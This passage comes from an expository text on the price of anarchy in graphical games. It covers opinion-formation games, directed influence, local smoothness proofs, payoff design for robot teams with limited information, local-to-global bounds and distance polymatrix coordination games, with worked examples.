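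The argument can fail for equilibria that may not exist. When bidders buy several items in simultaneous first-price auctions, the best allocation is generally hard to find, yet every pure equilibrium is optimal. This is possible because many such auctions have no pure equilibrium, and those that do may be the ones where the best allocation is easy to find.

Hardness also cannot explain losses in games whose best profile is obvious. For example, players can lose a factor of m in matching games where they all have the same m actions and every match is worth the same.

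## How the direction of influence and limits on information change the loss

In most of the games so far, neighbours affect each other and each player sees what her neighbours do. The loss can be much larger when influence runs one way, as from a columnist to her readers, or when a player can't see everyone whose choices matter to the common result, as when a robot loses radio contact with part of its team.

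### Opinions as compromises

Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, studied a game in which each person i has a fixed private view s_i and chooses an opinion z_i to express. Both are real numbers. She pays for departing from her own view and for disagreeing with her neighbours:

C_i = (z_i − s_i)² + sum of w(i, j)·(z_i − z_j)² over her neighbours j.

The weight w(i, j) measures how much player i minds disagreeing with j. Her best reply is the weighted average of her private view, with weight 1, and her neighbours' opinions, with weights w(i, j). If everyone keeps averaging, the opinions converge to the game's only equilibrium, in which people may still disagree. Because the equilibrium is unique, the price of anarchy equals the price of stability. Players here have costs, so both are the total cost at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total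 cost.

Suppose two people have private views 0 and 1, and the disagreement weight is 1. At equilibrium they express 1/3 and 2/3. Each person's cost is 1/9 for departing from her view plus 1/9 for disagreeing, so the total is 4/9. The opinions that minimize the total cost are 2/5 and 3/5, which give a total of 2/5, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 10/9. The two stay too far apart at equilibrium because neither takes into account that moving closer would also reduce the other's cost.

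With a disagreement weight of 1/2, the equilibrium opinions are 1/4 and 3/4, with a total cost of 3/8. The lowest possible total cost is 1/3, at opinions 1/3 and 2/3, so the ratio is now 9/8. For any weight w, the ratio is 1 + w/(1 + 2w)², which is highest at w = 1/2. It is close to 1 when w is very small, because disagreement hardly matters, and when w is very large, because the two players nearly agree.

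No undirected graph has a ratio above 9/8. We can write the private views as a sum of eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and the costs of these eigenvectors add up. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the ratio of the two costs is the same as for two people with w = λ/2, so it is at most 9/8. The ratio for the sum is therefore also at most 9/8.

Three people can also reach 9/8. This happens when someone with no view of her own is between two people with views −1 and 1, and all disagreement weights are 1. The equilibrium then costs 3/2 and the optimum 4/3. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (2025) uses a symmetric example of this kind to prove a lower bound on the loss in a model with multidimensional opinions and more general cost functions. Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2017), in *Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation*,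 found that if each person compromises with only a few of her acquaintances, the loss depends strongly on how many.

### One-way influence

The bound of 9/8 fails if influence runs one way. Suppose a columnist has private view 1 and 100 readers have private view 0. Each reader puts weight 1 on agreeing with the columnist, who does not care what the readers think. She expresses 1 at no cost. Each reader expresses 1/2 and has cost 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the total cost is 50. If the columnist expressed 0 instead, her cost would be 1 and the readers would also express 0, at no cost. The ratio is therefore at least 50, and it grows without limit as readers join, although no one's cost depends on more than one other person.

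A bound does exist if everyone exerts as much influence as she receives. In *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class of Directed Graphs*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2016) report two results by Bindel and co-authors for such graphs with weights of 1. The ratio is at most 2 on a directed cycle, and at most d + 1 if everyone influences d people and d people influence her.

With n people on the cycle, the worst ratio is 2(3 − 2c)/(5 − 4c), where c is the cosine of 360°/n. This is 10/9 for two people, who form an ordinary undirected pair, 8/7 for three and about 1.99 for 100. It approaches 2 as n grows but never reaches it. The private views that produce the worst ratio change gradually around the cycle.

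Chen, Chen and Lu extended the bound to graphs where influence is not balanced. Write w(i, i) for the weight that person i gives her own view. Suppose that for some ε > 0 and every i,

(total influence i exerts on others) × (1 + ε) ≤ w(i, i) + (total influence others exert on i).

The ratio is then at most 1 + 1/ε. On a directed cycle with weights of 1, everyone exerts a total influence of 1 and the right side of the condition is 2, so ε = 1 and the bound is 2. For the graphs with d links in each direction, ε = 1/d and the bound is d + 1. The condition also covers undirected graphs, but the bound is loose there. For the pair with views 0 and 1 and disagreement weight 1, the bound is 2, while the true ratio is 10/9.

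### Local smoothness

The proof uses a variant of the smoothness method. Ordinary smoothness considers what happens if each player switches all the way to her part in the best profile. Local smoothness, due to Roughgarden and Schoppmann, considers only small steps in that direction. Let z be any profile, o the best one, and C_i′(z) the slope of player i's cost as she changes her own opinion. The game is (λ, μ)-locally smooth if, for all z and o,

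sum over all players i of [C_i(z) + (o_i − z_i)·C_i′(z)] ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(z).

At an equilibrium every slope is 0, because otherwise some player could lower her cost by moving slightly. The left side is then C(z), and rearranging gives a ratio of at most λ/(1 − μ) if μ < 1. The same bound holds for correlated equilibria.

For opinion games, the left side equals the total cost after full switches minus a correction for each player. The correction is (o_i − z_i)² times the right side of the influence condition, that is, the weight on her own view plus the influence she receives. After i's full switch, her disagreement with j depends on (o_i − z_j)², and a standard inequality gives

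(o_i − z_j)² ≤ (1 + 1/ε)·(o_i − o_j)² + (1 + ε)·(o_j − z_j)².

The (o_i − o_j)² terms and the costs of departing from private views add up to at most (1 + 1/ε) times the optimal cost. The other terms contain (o_j − z_j)² multiplied by 1 + ε and by j's influence on others. Under the influence condition, j's correction is at least as large, so it cancels these terms. This gives λ = 1 + 1/ε and μ = 0.

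The condition cannot be relaxed much. Chen, Chen and Lu describe a tree in which everyone except the root follows only her parent, and most people have one follower while a few have two. The root's private view is 1 and everybody else's is 0. If 10% of the people have two followers, only they break the condition, yet the loss grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of people.

If a planner can fix the opinions of the people who break the condition at their values in the best profile, the bound applies to the rest. In the columnist example the planner only has to fix one person's opinion, but if there are 100 separate columnists who each have their own readers, the planner has to fix the opinions of all 100.

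### Players who see only some of the others

Suppose a team of robots plays a set-cover game, in which they have to cover locations that each have a value. Each robot chooses among the sets of locations it can reach, and a location counts once, however many robots cover it. The welfare is the total value covered. It may differ from the sum of the players' payoffs, since a designer chooses the payoffs to steer the team. The designer can base a robot's payoff only on the robots that robot sees, so the game is a graphical game with an arc from each robot to every robot it sees.

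A payoff rule pays a player, for each location she covers, the location's value multiplied by f(x), where x is the number of players she sees there, including herself. The marginal contribution rule pays her the full value of each location she covers where she sees nobody else. The communication-denied rule pays her the full value of every location she covers, whatever the others do. We want to find the largest ratio of the highest welfare to equilibrium welfare over all possible locations, values and choices, given only the rule and the network of who sees whom.

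Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, gave a linear programme that computes this ratio exactly for any network. It relies on the following steps:

- In a worst case, only two actions per player matter: the one she uses in the worst equilibrium and the one she uses in the best profile.
- Players who see the same people and whom the same people see form a class, and all members of a class get the same rule.
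- The type t of a location records, for each class j, how many members cover it only at equilibrium (a_j), only in the best profile (b_j) or in both (x_j).
- The unknowns are the total values θ(t) of the locations of each type.

Let A_t and B_t be the numbers of players who cover a location of type t at equilibrium and in the best profile, and let A_{t,j} be the number of those at equilibrium whom class j sees. Write w(x) for what x players together make of a location of value 1, so in set-cover games w(x) is 1 whenever x is at least 1. The programme then maximises the welfare of the best profile,

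sum over t of θ(t)·w(B_t),

while the equilibrium welfare, the sum of θ(t)·w(A_t), must equal 1. For each class j, it also requires that

sum over t of θ(t)·b_j·f_j(1 + A_{t,j}) ≤ sum over t of θ(t)·a_j·f_j(A_{t,j}).

Under this last condition, the members of a class would not gain in total by switching one at a time to their actions in the best profile. An equilibrium requires more, since no individual may gain. But splitting each location into equal pieces and rotating the pieces among the members of a class turns any solution of the programme into a game where all members of a class are in the same position. In that game, if the members don't gain in total, no member gains, so the programme's answer is exact.

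In a game with two players, Pat can cover only location 1, while Lou can cover location 1 or location 2. Both locations have value 1. Because Lou cannot see Pat, she gets f(1) at either location, so there is an equilibrium in which she chooses location 1. This equilibrium has welfare 1, while the best profile has welfare 2, so the ratio is at least 2 under every rule.

The equivalent dual programme has one unknown per class plus one more. For 15 players who all see one another, it has 452 constraints. If no two of the 15 belong to the same class, it has 4^15 constraints, more than a billion, so the method is practical only when the network has few classes. Each class's unknown multiplier appears in the dual only in products with that class's rule, so the products can serve as the unknowns, and a single linear programme then gives both the best rule and its ratio.

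These guarantees cover only games that have a pure equilibrium, and for some networks and rules, some games have none.

### How much missing information costs

Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, used the programme to find formulas for several kinds of network. In a set-cover game where everyone sees everyone, the best rule guarantees a ratio of e/(e − 1), about 1.58. If even one player cannot see one other player, no rule can guarantee less than 2, as Pat and Lou show.

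Call a player blind if she sees nobody but others see her, and isolated if she sees nobody and nobody sees her. The remaining players see everyone except the isolated ones. With n players, of whom κ are blind or isolated, the worst ratios are:

| Who sees whom | Best possible rule | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| everyone sees everyone | about 1.58 | 2 |
| in every pair at least one sees the other, but some links are missing | 2 | 2 |
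| κ blind or isolated players, at least one of them blind | 1 + κ, but at most n | 1 + κ, but at most n |
| κ isolated players, none blind | at least 1 + κ or n, whichever is smaller | 2 + κ, but at most n |

The third row gives a ratio of 3 for a network with one blind player, one isolated player and two normal ones. Suppose the blind player can cover location 0 or 1, the isolated player location 0 or 2, and the normal players only location 0, and each location has value 1. If everyone covers location 0, neither the blind nor the isolated player has a reason to move, so this is an equilibrium with welfare 1. The best profile covers all three locations and has welfare 3. Singh and Brown's introduction gives a ratio of 2 for this network, but that contradicts both their theorem and this example.

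The ratio is still 3 if we replace the blind player, the isolated player and the normal pair with three groups of any size whose members all see their own group.

The payoff rule can matter more than the number of missing links. Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, studied a broad class of payoff rules, including marginal contribution. Under these rules, each player gets at least what she adds to the welfare, and the payoffs total no more than the welfare. The welfare must also have diminishing returns, meaning that an addition is worth less when the team already covers more. If players with the same information form a group and there are τ groups, the worst ratio over all such rules is exactly 1 + τ.

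With four players who all see one another, there is one group and the ratio is 2. Removing three of the 12 links can leave every player with different information, which raises the ratio to 5. But in Grimsman and colleagues' example, every pair still has a link in at least one direction. The second row of the table therefore still gives a ratio of 2 if the designer uses marginal contribution in a set-cover game.

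Information does not improve the best possible ratio if players become more productive together. Suppose that x players at a location of value 1 create w(x), with w(1) = 1, and that each additional player adds at least as much as the one before. With n players, the best possible ratio is then w(n)/n on every network, and the communication-denied rule achieves it. For 10 players and w(x) = x², the ratio is 10.

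No rule can guarantee more than a fraction n/w(n) of the best possible welfare. Suppose each player can choose between her own location and a common one, and every location has value 1. If each stays at her own, none gains by moving to the common location alone, so this is an equilibrium, with welfare n instead of w(n). The communication-denied rule guarantees this fraction. At equilibrium, each player covers at least as much value as she would in the best profile. Welfare is at least the total value covered, since cooperation can only add to it, and in the best profile cooperation multiplies that total by at most w(n)/n.

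For cases between these extremes, Singh and Brown solved the programme numerically with 15 players and w(x) = x^d for d between 0 and 1. The rule that is best when all players see each other stayed close to optimal after some players became blind or isolated. With d = 0.75, the ratio under the best rule stays below 2 even if all 15 players are blind, while in a set-cover game it would be 15.

### From small groups to the whole game

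One can often compute the price of anarchy for small groups of players. In *The Local and Global Price of Anarchy of Graphical Games*, Ben-Zwi and Ronen (2008) showed how to combine these results into a bound for the whole game. Their method requires non-negative payoffs.

If we fix the actions of everyone outside a group, the members play a smaller game among themselves. The group's local price of anarchy is the worst price of anarchy of this smaller game over all the actions the outsiders might choose. Suppose we choose groups so that each player belongs to at most β of them, and at least one of them contains both the player and all her neighbours. If every group has a local price of anarchy of at most α, the price of anarchy of the whole game is at most α·β.

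The proof compares each group's equilibrium welfare with the highest total payoff its interior gets in any profile. Interior players' payoffs depend only on the actions of group members, so the group can achieve that total whatever outsiders do. The other members' payoffs cannot be negative, so the group's best welfare is at least that total. An equilibrium of the whole game is also an equilibrium within each group, so each group gets at least 1/α of its best welfare. Every player is in some group's interior, so the groups' equilibrium welfares add up to at least 1/α times the highest welfare of the whole game. That sum counts each player at most β times, so equilibrium welfare is at least 1/(αβ) of the highest welfare.

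The simplest choice is one group per player, containing her and her neighbours. Each player then belongs to at most Δ + 1 groups, so the bound is (Δ + 1)·α. On a grid, such a group has at most five members and eight outside neighbours. With two actions per player, checking a group requires at most 2^13 = 8,192 combinations, however large the grid is.

Ben-Zwi and Ronen proved that the bound is nearly exact in some games. Suppose the players stand on a grid that wraps around at the edges, and each chooses 0 or 1. A player gets 1 if she and all her neighbours choose 1. She gets 0.01 if she and some but not all of her neighbours choose 1, or if she and all her neighbours choose 0. Otherwise she gets 0. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, with one hundredth of the welfare the players would have if everyone chose 1.

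Take a group of five whose outside neighbours all choose 0. In the worst equilibrium, all five also choose 0, and their total welfare is 0.05. If all five chose 1, the player in the middle would get 1 and the other four 0.01 each, for a total of 1.04. The local price of anarchy is therefore 20.8, and the bound is 5 × 20.8 = 104, close to the true value of 100.

We can improve the bound if the groups overlap only a little. Suppose we divide a large grid into 20 × 20 blocks and add to each block the 80 players bordering it. Some players near the corners belong to three groups, so β is 3, but most belong to only one. Ben-Zwi and Ronen showed that we can replace β with the average number of groups per player, weighted by the players' payoffs in the worst equilibrium. If these payoffs are all equal, the average is 480/400 = 1.2. If we don't know the worst equilibrium, we can use ξ, the smallest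 share of a group's payoff that its interior receives in any equilibrium of the group. The bound is then α/ξ, provided the interiors don't overlap.

Ben-Zwi and Ronen did not find a similar result for the price of stability. An obstacle is that the best equilibrium of the whole game need not be the best one within each group.

### Payoffs from distant edges

*Distance Polymatrix Coordination Games* (Aloisio, Flammini and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which players benefit from edges they don't belong to, as a researcher may benefit when two of her colleagues work well together. The two players on an edge each receive the same non-negative payoff from it, which depends on their actions. A player one step away from the edge gets a fraction α₂ of this payoff, a player two steps away gets a fraction α₃, and so on up to some maximum distance. The fractions never increase with distance. Each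 player also has a private payoff for each action.

The loss can be infinite if only single players can deviate, as in the coordination games where players have different actions. For k-equilibria with k ≥ 2, where groups of up to k players can switch together, the price of anarchy with n players is at most

(2 + α₂·(n − 2))·(n − 1)/(k − 1).

If α₂ = 0, this is Rahn and Schäfer's bound for ordinary coordination games. For 100 players and k = 10, the bound is 22 when α₂ = 0 and 561 when α₂ = 1/2.

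The bound is exact on a star. Suppose every match on the common action is worth 1, and the center player can instead get a private payoff of k − 1 from another action. If she deviates in a group of k, she can match at most k − 1 others, so she does not gain. Everybody playing the other action is therefore a k-equilibrium, with welfare k − 1. If everybody chose the common action, each match would also benefit the n − 2 players outside it, but the center player's payoff does not include those benefits.

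When nobody has more than Δ neighbours, the bound doesn't depend on the number of players. At most 2(Δ − 1)^(h−1) players are exactly h − 1 steps away from any given edge, which limits how often the welfare counts its payoff. For Δ = 3 and fractions that halve with each step, the worst price of anarchy lies between these values for every k ≥ 2:

| Payoffs reach players who are | At least | At most |
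|---|---|---|
| on the edge itself | 3 | 6 |
| up to one step away | 3 | 12 |
| up to two steps away | 3.6 | 18 |

Even the best equilibrium can be almost as bad as the worst. Aloisio and colleagues constructed a game with two hubs who are neighbours of each other and of everyone else. For 100 players, k = 10 and α₂ = 1/2, its price of stability is about 335. The game has a poor equilibrium in which each hub takes a private payoff. Profiles with high welfare are not stable because the hubs keep changing strategies. When both cooperate, one gains by leaving on its own, and the other then leaves too. Once both have left, they gain by returning together.
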